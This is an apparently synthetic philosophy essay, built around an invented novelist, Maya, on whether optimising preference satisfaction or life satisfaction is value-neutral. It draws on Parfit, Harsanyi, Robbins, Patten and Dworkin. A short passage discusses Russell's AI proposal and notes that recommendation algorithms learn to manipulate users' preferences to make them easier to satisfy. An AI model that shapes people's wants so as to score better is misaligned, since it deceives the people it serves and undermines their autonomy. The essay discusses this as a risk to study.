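# Whether choosing a theory of well-being to optimise is value-neutral

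## Theories of well-being and the meanings of neutrality

Well-being is what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for people mostly because of what it buys, whereas philosophers have proposed that things such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge are good for people in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses "good for" to distinguish this kind of value from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but that leaves open whether giving was good for the giver. Many writers use "welfare" to mean the same thing as "well-being".

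A government, charity or AI designer that sets out to make people better off needs a theory of well-being, which is an account of what being better off consists in. Philosophers have disagreed about which theory is right since Plato. The dispute matters in practice to anyone who wants to optimise well-being, which means choosing whatever scores highest on a stated measure of it. Some people hold that one theory, usually the one that equates well-being with satisfying people's own preferences, is neutral in this dispute. Whether they are right depends on the content of the theories and on what "neutral" means.

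### Four theories and one novelist

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories (here called preference theories) and objective-list theories, and most philosophers have kept this division. Social scientists and officials often work with life satisfaction, which is arguably a fourth type.

An invented case helps to compare them. Maya works long, unhappy hours on a novel that few people will read. She wants to continue, but she could take an easier job that she would enjoy. An adviser can encourage either choice.

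Hedonism is the theory that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain or suffering. It is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit Maya if she never enjoys it. A hedonist adviser would compare how the rest of her life would feel if she took the job and if she kept working on the book. For Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. On the facts given, the adviser should recommend the job, unless pride in the finished book would outweigh the bad years or giving up the book would leave Maya with lasting regret.

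That advice depends on what counts as pleasure, which hedonists disagree about. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are more valuable by their nature, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal comfort. Parfit describes a different version, Preference-Hedonism, on which the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers, knowing what both are like. His example is Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. If Maya feels the same way about her hours at the desk, a Preference-Hedonist should tell her to carry on.

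The standard objection to hedonism comes from Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick describes a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you like, such as the experience of writing a great novel, for life and without your knowing that you are in it. If only experience matters, the adviser could do nothing better for Maya than plug her in. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. In a 1989 version, he added that he was not appealing to our desires, and that connection with reality is important whether or not we want it.

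Surveys support Nozick's guess that most people would refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* entry reports that 84% of participants in one study of his original scenario were against plugging in, as were 71% in another study that used a shorter text. It is less clear what these refusals prove. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014), who ran the first of these studies, argues that the usual scenarios trigger status quo bias, a preference for whatever life one already has, and he tested versions meant to reduce it. According to Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Weijers and the philosopher Felipe De Brigard both concluded from their experiments that such intuitions do not undermine hedonism. Hedonists can also say that it is useful to believe novels and friendships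 have worth apart from the pleasure they bring, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it. And because a refusal directly shows only what people want, a conclusion about what is good for them needs a further premise, which a hedonist will reject.

That premise comes from preference theory, the theory that well-being is getting what one wants, or would want under stated conditions. The theory explains what is wrong with the machine, since Maya wants to write a novel and in the tank she writes nothing. It also gives each person the final say over what is good for them. Economists adopted it for a more practical reason. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed.

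Since Maya wants to go on, the adviser's answer looks obvious. But which of her wants count?

- *Present or lifelong.* A theory that counts only present desires gives absurd results for a boy who, furious at his mother, wants at this moment to shoot himself. So most preference theorists look at the whole life.
- *All desires or only global ones.* A "summative" theory adds up every desire that a person fulfils, weighted by its strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. Parfit objects with a case of addiction. Someone injects you with a drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is always to hand. The sum of fulfilled desires goes up, yet hardly anyone would think the life better. Parfit therefore prefers "global" theories, which count only desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. For Maya the difference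 could decide the matter: an easy job might satisfy dozens of small daily wishes, while her global preference is to be a novelist.
- *Actual or informed.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young monk, raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like. Maya may never have held a job she enjoyed. If she would want the job once she knew what it was like, and knew how few readers the novel would find, an informed-preference theorist has to say whether the adviser should follow the Maya in the room or the better-informed one.
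- *Which desires are about her own life.* Suppose the novel finds its readers only after Maya's death. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts desires about one's own life, her life will have gone better for it, though she never knew.

Preferences that depend on the choice itself raise another difficulty. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening with *King Lear*, and being glad afterwards whichever he chose. Similarly, Maya might be glad of the novel if she finishes it and glad of the job if she takes it. Parfit would compare how strong the preferences would be on each path. An adviser who follows him must therefore forecast Maya's preferences on both paths, though she will take only one.

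The best-known objection to preference theories applies even when people are fully informed. John Rawls imagined a gifted mathematician who knows every alternative and still most wants to count blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A committed preference theorist accepts that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others take the case to show that the theory gets the relation between desire and value backwards. On their view, we want to write a great novel because we think it is worth doing, and wanting to write it doesn't make it worthwhile.

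Objective-list theorists agree with that complaint, because they hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His list of bad things includes being deceived and losing one's liberty. On this view, the mathematician wastes her life because counting grass realises almost nothing on the list of goods. The usual objection is that the theory is elitist, since it implies that something can be good for Maya even if she has no interest in it, and it is not obvious who is entitled to tell her so. One reply, which Parfit also sketches, is a hybrid theory on which the good consists in both having such things and wanting or enjoying them, with neither worth much alone.

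As for advice, a bare commitment to objective goods gives none. The adviser needs the list and some idea of the weights. Developing a talent speaks for the novel. If friendship and enjoyment are also on the list, and Maya's hours have cost her both, the job may come out ahead. There is even a question whether a novel with few readers is a smaller achievement than one with many. (Some theorists derive their list from perfectionism, the view that a good life develops human capacities, which narrows the choice without settling the weights.)

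Life-satisfaction theory holds that well-being is a person's favourable judgement of their own life as a whole. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on its appeal: unhappy philosophers might still be satisfied with their lives because they think their work is worthwhile and value that more than pleasure, while people in a pleasant small town might long for the city. Maya may well resemble the philosophers. If she judges her life a good one but would judge it a failure in an office job, then on this theory the adviser should encourage the novel.

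Plant's main objection is that such judgements can change for any reason. You might decide one day that all that matters is having studied philosophy, which you have, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England. The theory implies that your well-being would fall from the maximum to the minimum overnight, though nothing else had changed. This is awkward for an adviser, because the easiest way to help Maya would be to persuade her to rate her present life a ten. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of the theory, requires that the judgement be informed and free of manipulation, which would rule out satisfaction based on a false belief that one has many readers. Plant replies that Maya could still base her verdict on anything she likes. He also argues that the theory is really a global preference theory, since people judge their lives by comparing them with how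 they want them to go.

Parfit observed that preference theorists and hedonists of his preferred kind can specify what is good for Maya by describing what she prefers, or would prefer if she knew the facts, whereas an objective-list theorist has to appeal to alleged facts about value. He calls the first two accounts "purely descriptive", but that does not make them neutral. It is still a value judgement that finishing the novel is good for Maya because she wants to, and a hedonist can reject that judgement while accepting that she wants to finish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that intuition, or reflective judgement, is all anyone has to go on in drawing up an objective list, and that the same is true of the other theories.

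### Measure, scope and aggregation

Suppose now that the adviser works for a public programme with thousands of clients and an instruction to optimise well-being. Besides a theory, the programme needs a measure that can stand in for well-being, a decision about whose well-being counts, and a rule for adding up gains to different people. In symbols, it might choose the option *a* with the highest value of

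Σ g(mᵢ(a)), summed over every person *i* in the group N,

where mᵢ(a) is person *i*'s score on the measure if the programme does *a*, N is the set of people who count, and g fixes how much a given score contributes to the total. The theory of well-being appears nowhere in the formula. It is the standard by which one judges whether m measures the right thing.

People often confuse theories of well-being with measures of it. The UK Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on well-being. Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives overall. An official can use these scores without believing that well-being *is* life satisfaction. Some hedonists use them as a proxy for happiness, and Plant, who rejects the life satisfaction theory, thinks the data are useful. The Day Reconstruction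 Method instead asks people to divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt in each. Maya could score eight on the survey question and very low on the Day Reconstruction Method, and we would need a theory of well-being to judge which score is misleading.

The theory also affects who can be in N. Plant points out that young children and some animals cannot judge their lives as a whole, so, on the life-satisfaction theory, nothing can go better or worse for them. Hedonism includes any creature that feels pleasure or pain.

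Aggregation raises moral questions of its own. Suppose the programme can raise either Maya's score from 3 to 5 or a contented neighbour's from 7 to 9.5. On a plain sum, the neighbour's gain is larger, by 2.5 points to 2. If g is the square root, which gives extra weight to gains among the badly off, Maya's gain counts for about 0.50 and the neighbour's for about 0.44, so the programme should help Maya. Two officials could agree about what well-being is and still disagree about which of these methods to use. Adding up well-being within a single life is also a choice. Nozick observed that most people would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of declining happiness with the same total.

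The question of neutrality is mainly about the choice of theory. The other decisions matter to it when they introduce a theory, as when a programme adopts a survey question because the data are cheap and then treats the answers as well-being itself.

### Three kinds of neutrality

Most of the vocabulary comes from political philosophy, where liberals have long argued over whether the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good. A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life worth living. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* gives definitions that carry over well. The state violates *neutrality of justification* when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. It violates *neutrality of aim* when it adopts a policy to make some conception more or less successful. It violates *neutrality of effect* when a policy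 makes one conception more or less successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and no other policy makes up the difference.

Maya's adviser can pass one of these tests and fail another. The programme might steer every struggling writer towards salaried work because salaries bring in tax. If nobody in the office thinks comfort is better than art or wants fewer novels, the justification and the aim are both neutral. The effect is not, because people who devote their lives to writing find it harder to live as they think best.

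Another adviser might have no favourite between the desk and the office, and encourage all clients in whatever they have chosen, because the adviser believes a self-chosen life is better than an obedient one. This aim is neutral between Maya's options, but its justification is not neutral, since a tradition that prizes obedience would reject it. Patten stresses that neutrality for non-neutral reasons is quite ordinary. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship.

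A less clear case is a town that depends on its literary festival and pays the adviser to keep novelists writing. The town wants the income, which implies no view about the worth of novels. Patten discusses legislators who establish the majority religion because they expect this to make the state more legitimate in many citizens' eyes, and so more effective in pursuing its other objectives. He counts their aim as neutral because they are seeking those social consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry describes a stricter formulation, which also forbids promoting one conception of the good as a means to a neutral end. The town passes Patten's test but fails the stricter one. The same entry notes that any test of aims is hard to apply in practice, because officials' aims are often hidden, whereas the reasons they give in public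 can be examined.

Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost no policy satisfies it. Patten points out that even basic liberties make life harder for unpopular ways of living, which would keep more followers if people could not leave. So a critic who shows only that optimising preferences, for example, helps some conceptions of the good more than others has shown something true of nearly every policy. Patten favours another standard, neutrality of treatment, which concerns how much help the state gives each conception, not the results. A town that opens its field equally to softball and cricket treats both alike, even if too few people play cricket to make up a game.

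Neutrality of justification is the most demanding kind of neutrality that the choice of a theory of well-being could realistically meet. It requires a reason for optimising pleasure, preference satisfaction or life satisfaction that does not assume that one conception of the good is better than another. Merely believing a theory raises no problem of political neutrality, because a person can hold a highly elitist theory of well-being and also think that nobody may interfere with how others live. The problem arises when someone with influence over other people sets out to raise their well-being as the theory measures it.

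If the choice is not value-neutral, it is value-laden, which means that it rests on a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement and not on facts and logic alone. People can argue for and against such judgements, as the cases of the addict and the mathematician show, so being value-laden does not make the choice arbitrary. It does not make the choice subjective either, since objective-list theorists make openly value-laden claims and hold that these are true whatever anyone feels. A value-laden choice can also be correct. The judgement that agony is bad for the person who suffers it is clearly value-laden, and very few people think it mistaken.

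Four answers to the charge of taking sides have serious defenders. The first is that satisfying preferences is neutral, because an adviser who helps Maya get what she wants adds no view of her own about what Maya should want. The second is that nobody needs a theory, because governments and charities can relieve pain, cure disease or widen people's options without settling what well-being is. The third, held by some scientists and philosophers of science, is to keep values outside the research by stating the assumption openly ("if well-being is life satisfaction, then…") and letting others decide whether to accept it. The fourth is that neutrality is the wrong standard, and that someone who wants to do Maya good should find out which theory is true, or best supported, and act on it.

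## Whether satisfying people's own preferences is a neutral aim

Many economists have long judged policies by how far people get what they want, and some AI researchers want to build machines that aim to give people what they want.

### The case for preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave the philosophical version. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he rejects hedonism because people often want things other than pleasure. Someone who works on a hard problem may mainly want to solve it, and Harsanyi sees no reason to prejudge people's aims in a moral theory. He also rejects the view of the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wanted to promote "mental states of intrinsic worth" such as those of friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replies that people clearly have other purposes in life, and he doubts that anyone could prove they shouldn't.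 He therefore adopts a principle of preference autonomy, under which, in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

Robbins (1932) gave the classic statement of economists' worry about comparing pleasures in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, where he argued that science cannot compare different people's satisfactions. We can settle a disagreement about which of two goods A prefers by asking A or watching A choose, but no test can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied, and a blood test would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. Economists can avoid the problem by working with each person's own ranking of the options, inferred from that person's choices. Thoma (2020) describes this as humility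 about other people's interests. Haybron and Alexandrova (2013), in *Paternalism in economics*, call the approach "minimalism", because its supporters hope to keep their moral commitments to a minimum.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the idea to machines. He sets out three principles: a machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because it may be wrong, it has reason to leave alone whatever it doesn't understand and to let people switch it off. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) find that most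 approaches to alignment (making an AI system act in accordance with chosen goals, instructions or values) share assumptions of this kind.

Russell also thinks that his proposal avoids taking sides. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels had objected that humanity has no single conception of the good life for AI to serve. Russell replied, in *Human-Compatible AI*, which Gardels published, that "putting in values" is the mistake to avoid. He would rather speak of preferences, a word that seems to him free of moral preconceptions. Machines would learn which life each person would prefer, with billions of separate models if necessary. A machine that maximised the total would then follow communitarian preferences when its actions affected only communitarians, and individualist ones when they affected only individualists.

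Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People disagree about what makes a life good, and no test settles the matter.
2. So someone who wants to benefit other people should not judge their ends.
3. What is good for a person is getting what that person wants.
4. So whoever satisfies people's preferences makes them better off without judging their ends.

### From "I do not judge" to "this is good for you"

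The third line does not follow from the second. "I do not judge your ends" describes an adviser's restraint, while "Getting what you want is what is good for you" is a claim about Maya that competes with other claims about her. A hedonist could refrain from criticising her plans and still believe that the novel is making her worse off. Some economists take this step in a single sentence. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes a formulation on which one policy is better for a person than another if and only if that person would choose it. He thinks this is a mistake, even for informed and rational preferences.

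Robbins was one of the most influential advocates of value-free economics, but he rejected the inference that would have made preference satisfaction a value-free goal. He wrote that showing that an arrangement satisfies demand more fully than any other does not prove that it is desirable: "There is no penumbra of approbation round the theory of equilibrium." He added that a society might rank other ends above even the greatest freedom of choice.

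It is hard to hold Robbins's position and still give advice. Robbins offered the fullest possible satisfaction of individual demands as an example of an end that economists can study neutrally. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, replies that this looks more like a value to honour than an achievable objective. Some economists try to avoid the problem by using "welfare" as a technical label for a person's ranking of options. That usage is neutral enough, but then the fact that a policy raises someone's "welfare" gives nobody a reason to adopt it.

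Harsanyi does argue for the third line, saying that the remark that someone wants what is bad for him makes sense only if the want conflicts with his own deeper preferences. But a hedonist can take the remark to mean that the thing will hurt him. The fact that people pursue much besides pleasure doesn't help Harsanyi either, because hedonism about well-being is a view about what benefits people, whatever they pursue. He demands proof from Moore, but nobody has proved that people should get what they want. Harsanyi might answer that when no theory can be proved, deferring to the person concerned is the decent default. Perhaps it is, but that is a judgement about how to treat people. In Patten's terms, the adviser's aim may be neutral between the novel and the job, while the justification favours preference theory over its rivals.

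### Three versions of Maya

Even if we accept the third line, the adviser still has to find out what Maya wants, and the answer depends on which evidence the adviser uses.

In the first version, the adviser looks only at Maya's choices. Most mornings she goes to her desk, which suggests that she prefers the novel. But she declines the job if it is offered on a Monday and accepts it if it is offered at the end of a bad week. Behavioural economists have found many inconsistencies of this kind. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) describes a cautious response by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Where choices vary with the setting, they leave the ranking open, unless the person has demonstrably misunderstood the options.

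The adviser can't get an answer for Maya from this rule without first deciding which features of a setting have no bearing on her welfare. If her exhaustion on Friday is just noise, the adviser should ignore what she chose that day, but if exhaustion is typical of a writer's life, that choice may be the best evidence available. The adviser can't determine which is true from her choices alone.

Suppose next that Maya prefers the novel to the job, the job to teaching, and teaching to the novel. The adviser must break the circle to rank them. Economists often defend this by pointing out that someone with circular preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, only poorer. Mongin replies that this defence takes a position on one of her ends, namely not losing money. He thinks each consistency condition an economist adds arguably brings in a value judgement. Fumagalli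 points to experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the circle. That is a fair reply for those people, but if Maya notices the circle and doesn't mind it, an adviser who removes it is imposing a standard on her.

In the second version, the adviser asks Maya what she wants. She says she wants the job, as she has every spring for six years, and goes back to her desk. Following her behaviour assumes that her habits express her will, while following her words gives her considered declarations more authority than her habits. Haybron and Alexandrova argue that standard economic policy analysis, despite its minimalism, often leads to deeply paternalistic recommendations. Maya's case suggests how that could happen, because an office that considered only her choices would keep her at her desk despite what she says she wants.

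Harsanyi would consult the third Maya. He distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Suppose Maya would choose the job if she were rested and calm, had already spent a year in it, and had an accurate forecast that she would have forty readers. Harsanyi's adviser would then recommend the job, even though she came in for help with chapter nine.

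Whether that counts as deferring to Maya depends on how "relevant" and "most conducive" are interpreted. Calm may be the right mood for deciding whether to make art, or the job may look better to the calm Maya because she has lost what drove her to write. Fumagalli reports several objections to such idealised preferences. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden call the notions of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative", and the philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a real person would always accept the authority of a fully informed version of herself. The philosopher Alexander Sarch warns that the account may be circular. If full information includes the true theory of well-being, the account amounts to saying that well-being is whatever you would want if you knew what well-being was.

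Fumagalli defends a milder view, which requires only that preferences be reasonably consistent and based on accurate information about the options. He argues that satisfying such preferences tends to serve people's own goals better, and that researchers can check choices against other evidence, such as answers to factual questions that show whether someone understood the options. This answers much of the worry about impossible ideals. But he concedes that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences typically rest on evaluative assumptions about welfare, which he attributes to the concept of welfare rather than to the theory. He defends preference theory well as a plausible view, but he gives up the claim that it is neutral.

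### Other people, malice and deprivation

Other people hold some of the strongest preferences that bear on Maya's life. Suppose her father's desire that she stop writing is stronger than her desire to continue. Simply adding up preferences would then favour her father. Sen and Williams describe a similar case, in which Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They think A has a claim over his own reading and none over hers, so the stronger desire may matter less. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences serves a similar purpose. The economist James Mirrlees proposed ignoring some effects of this type, where A could simply decide not to be unhappy about B's reading. Either way, the optimiser needs a view about what each person is entitled to decide, or about which kinds of unhappiness people ought to get over.

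Harsanyi goes further and gives no weight to sadism, envy, resentment and malice, however well informed. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help that person hurt another out of spite. If a rival novelist wants Maya's book to fail because Maya wrote it, a programme that counts this wish partly serves spite, but excluding the wish requires a judgement about which ends should count. Deciding which preferences to exclude also takes judgement, because a wish merely to outsell Maya could be envy or ambition.

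A defender could say that Harsanyi's exclusion applies only to how people's well-being is added up, not to what well-being is. On this reading, Maya's failure would be good for the rival, but the programme does not provide it. That is consistent, but the programme is still not neutral between people's ends. Anyone who thinks that moral goodness is part of well-being will also deny that the rival gains anything. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general account of which interests are legitimate. Russell is in a similar position. He lists the preferences of evil people among his open problems, and he told Gardels that if another person's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life takes priority "every time".

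Preferences shaped by deprivation raise a different difficulty because they look harmless. Sen and Williams observe that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may have had no experience that would teach her to want it. Similarly, Maya might want only the easy job because her family and school taught her that people like her don't write books. If the programme goes by her actual preferences, finding her that job counts as a success, and people who have learned to expect little are easy to satisfy.

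More information may not help, since she might know everything about publishing and still feel that it isn't for her. To discount her preference, the adviser needs a view about which upbringings distort people's wants. The original Maya's ambition also had a source, perhaps a teacher who adored novels, and few people would call that a distortion. Qizilbash argues in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* that theorists who tighten the conditions on which desires count, to deal with adaptation, make it more likely that policies will override what people actually want. Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein look to democratic deliberation for an answer. That may be a fairer way to decide which wants to discount, but the public would still be making a value judgement.

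### When the optimiser can change what people want

Parfit noticed that a person's preferences may depend on which path she takes. Suppose Maya now rates a life of writing at 8 out of 10 and a life in the job at 3. If she wrote, she would still rate that life at 8, but if she took the job, she would come to rate it at 9. Writing therefore scores higher by her present preferences, but the job scores higher if each life is rated by the preferences she would have while living it. This matters much more if the programme can choose her preferences too. If a short course of persuasion could bring her to rate either life at 10, the programme could achieve the highest score by running the course, regardless of her circumstances.

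Russell treats this as a serious problem for AI. He argues that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably, and he wants future systems to have no incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Counting only the preferences people had before the system influenced them would guard against this, but it would also give a teacher no credit for a pupil's new love of mathematics and ignore a recovered addict's gratitude. Telling education from manipulation requires a standard for legitimate influence. *Shaping people's preferences*, an article on tobacco control, traces the concern about such influence to a liberal principle that governments should not dictate what people are supposed to want. Nobody can derive that principle from a score of satisfied preferences, because a preference that someone else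 instilled scores as well as any other once it is satisfied.

### Preferences as evidence, or as a matter of respect

A defender can give up the claim that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. One option, which Hausman favours, is to treat preferences as fallible evidence of well-being, whatever well-being turns out to be. This preserves much of the economists' practice and drops the disputed third line, but the defender then needs some reason to trust the evidence.

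The other option is to treat deference as a rule of respect. Plant denies that people are the final authority on their own well-being, but allows that democratic legitimacy or justice may require us to respect their views about it, even where ignoring those views would do them more good. Qizilbash (2021) explains in *Informed Preference Consequentialism, Contractarianism and Libertarian Paternalism* that Sugden's related theory grounds morality in agreement and measures people's advantage by their opportunities. An adviser who thinks this way helps Maya with chapter nine because it is her life. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can accept that reason without changing their minds about what is good for her.

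The adviser can then no longer report that Maya is better off. Respect also fits poorly with optimising. Respecting Maya's decision gives her something like a veto over changes to her own career, whereas an optimiser weighs her wishes against her father's. The rule is also value-laden, because people who put obedience above self-direction will reject it.

At least part of Russell's proposal looks stronger in this light. His main reason for keeping machines uncertain and deferential is that a capable machine with the wrong objective could be disastrous and very hard to stop. People with quite different theories of well-being can accept that reason, but it doesn't show that a machine that had learned our preferences should then satisfy them as fully as possible.

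### Life satisfaction as a rival

Life satisfaction arguably has a better claim to neutrality than preference satisfaction. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant argues that it is the only account on which people decide what makes their own lives go well. Hedonists hold that pleasure benefits you whatever you think of it. Most preference theories count some wants that you disown, so Parfit's addict does better with every dose even if she denies it. The exception is the global preference theory, which Plant thinks is the life-satisfaction theory under another name. On that theory, if Maya is miserable but firmly judges the novel to be the better life, she is right, because she sets the standard. Social scientists sometimes give the same reason for using life-satisfaction surveys, which the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues have called "democratic".

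Plant objects that people could then do well by setting themselves trivially easy standards, which he calls *automaximisation*. To have the highest possible well-being, you need only decide that your life is going as well as it could. Plant reports that he has decided this about his own life, as a precaution, because it takes almost no effort. Sumner's conditions on the judgement don't rule this out. You could rate your life a ten because Paris is the capital of France, which is true and which nobody tricked you into believing. A theorist could insist on better reasons, but then you would no longer be the one who decides what counts as doing well.

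Plant compares the problem to a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*, about whether the gods love things because they are good or whether things are good because the gods love them. Is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is because it's going well? If the first is right, any judgement I make about how well my life is going is true because I make it. If the second is right, there is a standard that doesn't depend on my judgement, and we still have to argue about what that standard is.

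Someone who seriously recommends a simple life gives reasons for thinking it a good one, and the location of the French capital is not a reason of that kind. To that extent, the objection that some standards are too easy seems to withstand the reply that it takes a side against traditions that advise people to want less. The objection arises because the theory puts no limits on what a person may count as a good life, which is also what made the theory look neutral.

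In one sense, the theory also overrules people. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, credits the philosopher Roger Crisp with a point about someone who says, "My well-being isn't whatever I think it is. It's happiness." A hedonist and a life-satisfaction theorist agree that happiness makes this person's life go well, but the life-satisfaction theorist says it does so because of the person's own judgement, which is what the person denied.

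Satisfying people's own preferences can also require choosing between their earlier and later selves. Plant describes a student who parties hard, loves it and is very satisfied with life. In old age, the same person has become somewhat puritanical and concludes that those years went badly. Plant sees people's ability to revise their verdicts in this way as one of the theory's attractions. But a charity deciding whether to help the student today has to choose which verdict to act on, and if it chooses the later one, it is assuming that the older self is wiser.

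## Dworkin's and Rawls's case that every measure of welfare takes sides

A programme could look beyond preferences and life satisfaction for a measure of welfare that suits everyone better. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) argued in *What Is Equality?* that the usual candidates all fail, and the political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Both thought that institutions should distribute the means people use to live their lives, rather than try to equalise or maximise welfare itself.

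Dworkin asks what a community should equalise if it wants to treat its members as equals. He imagines a rich man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to enter politics, one is a poet who needs little, and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants them to be equal in welfare, he will leave them different sums. If he wants them to be equal in resources, and they already have about the same wealth, he may well divide the estate evenly.

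Dworkin looks for a measure of welfare that captures something that matters fundamentally to everyone, and doesn't find one. As he reconstructs it, equality of welfare is appealing because it would make people equal in something of that kind. Money is only a means, and economists adopted the concept of welfare to describe what is fundamental in life. A father who merely equalises his children's bank balances may therefore seem to have confused the means with the end.

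### Whose disappointments count

Dworkin begins with what he calls success theories, which measure people's welfare by how far they fulfil their preferences. *Political* preferences are about how the community should distribute goods and opportunities to other people. *Impersonal* preferences are about things other than anyone's life or situation, such as the progress of science. *Personal* preferences are about one's own experiences and circumstances.

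Counting political preferences has a repellent result. A community that equalised the satisfaction of all preferences would owe a racist extra money to make up for his dissatisfaction that black people have as much as white people. Harsanyi would ignore the racist's preference because it is malicious. Dworkin would ignore it because it conflicts with justice, however sincere the racist may be, and he accepts that a community must then also ignore the view of a decent person who thinks that aristocrats should have more. A community that counted every preference would also have to compensate selfish people because, unlike benevolent people, they gain no satisfaction when poverty falls.

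Dworkin illustrates the problem with impersonal preferences through Charles, who believes that the world gets worse whenever a species dies out. His community builds a useful dam that wipes out the snail darter, a small fish. Charles is so upset, and cares so little about anything else, that only a vast payment, which he would spend on lobbying, could bring his satisfaction back to the general level. Dworkin thinks that Charles was entitled to a vote, a chance to argue his case and perhaps some weight for his disappointment in the cost-benefit analysis, but that equality doesn't entitle him to the money. A defender of equal satisfaction who replies that the community should compensate only reasonable preferences needs a theory of which preferences are reasonable, and Dworkin expects any such theory to rest on a prior view of each person's fair share.

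Dworkin finds it plausible to count only the remaining kind, personal preferences, since a liberal state can try to make people equal in their own circumstances without realising everyone's vision of the world. He admits that this restriction might seem to damage the idea's original appeal, because people differ in how much they care about their own lives compared with their causes. Such a measure leaves out almost everything that matters to Charles, though it captures nearly everything that matters to a contented homebody.

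### Success, enjoyment and a valuable life

People can judge the success of even their own lives in more than one way. Dworkin calls achieving the goals you set yourself *relative success*, and having a valuable life *overall success*, which each person judges by their own convictions about what gives life value. Someone who could be a brilliant lawyer but only a good artist might choose law because they would be better at it, while another person with the same talents might choose art because they think it much more important than anything lawyers do.

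Suppose a community tries to make people equal in relative success. A man of limited talents sets himself modest goals because it is so important to him to succeed at something. An adventurer sets himself almost impossible goals because the challenge gives his life meaning. The community would presumably give much more money to the adventurer, even though he cares less about succeeding. But a standard of comparison can be biased towards one man's values even when the other gets more money. This one counts the two men as equals once they have the same chance of reaching their goals, and only the modest man thinks that this is what matters.

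Dworkin makes the same objection to equalising enjoyment, which he defines broadly as any conscious state that people want for its own sake. Nearly everyone values enjoyment, but almost nobody pursues it alone, and people differ greatly in how much of it they would give up for other things. Of two scholars who both value creative work, one may be willing to sacrifice far more company and reputation for it. Making them equal in enjoyment could leave the more devoted scholar far behind in what she cares about most. Dworkin also mentions the familiar figure of the poet who works in constant misery because any other life would be a failure. A measure of enjoyment would record the poet's misery but not the reason for accepting it.

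Overall success looks like a better measure because it consists in people's own verdicts on their lives, much as life satisfaction does. Dworkin tests it with the example of Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, similar health, moderately successful careers and about the same day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks that any ordinary life full of projects is valuable, while Jill thinks that most such lives are failures. Jack will therefore rate his own life much higher than Jill rates hers. A community committed to equal overall success would transfer money from Jack to Jill, even though they differ only in their philosophy.

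Asking Jack and Jill for a comparison instead of a flat rating doesn't help. Suppose they are asked how far their present lives fall short of the best lives they could have with unlimited resources. Jack believes he could then discover how the universe began, which makes his present life look paltry. Jill has no comparable dream, so on this measure Jack now appears worse off and should get the money.

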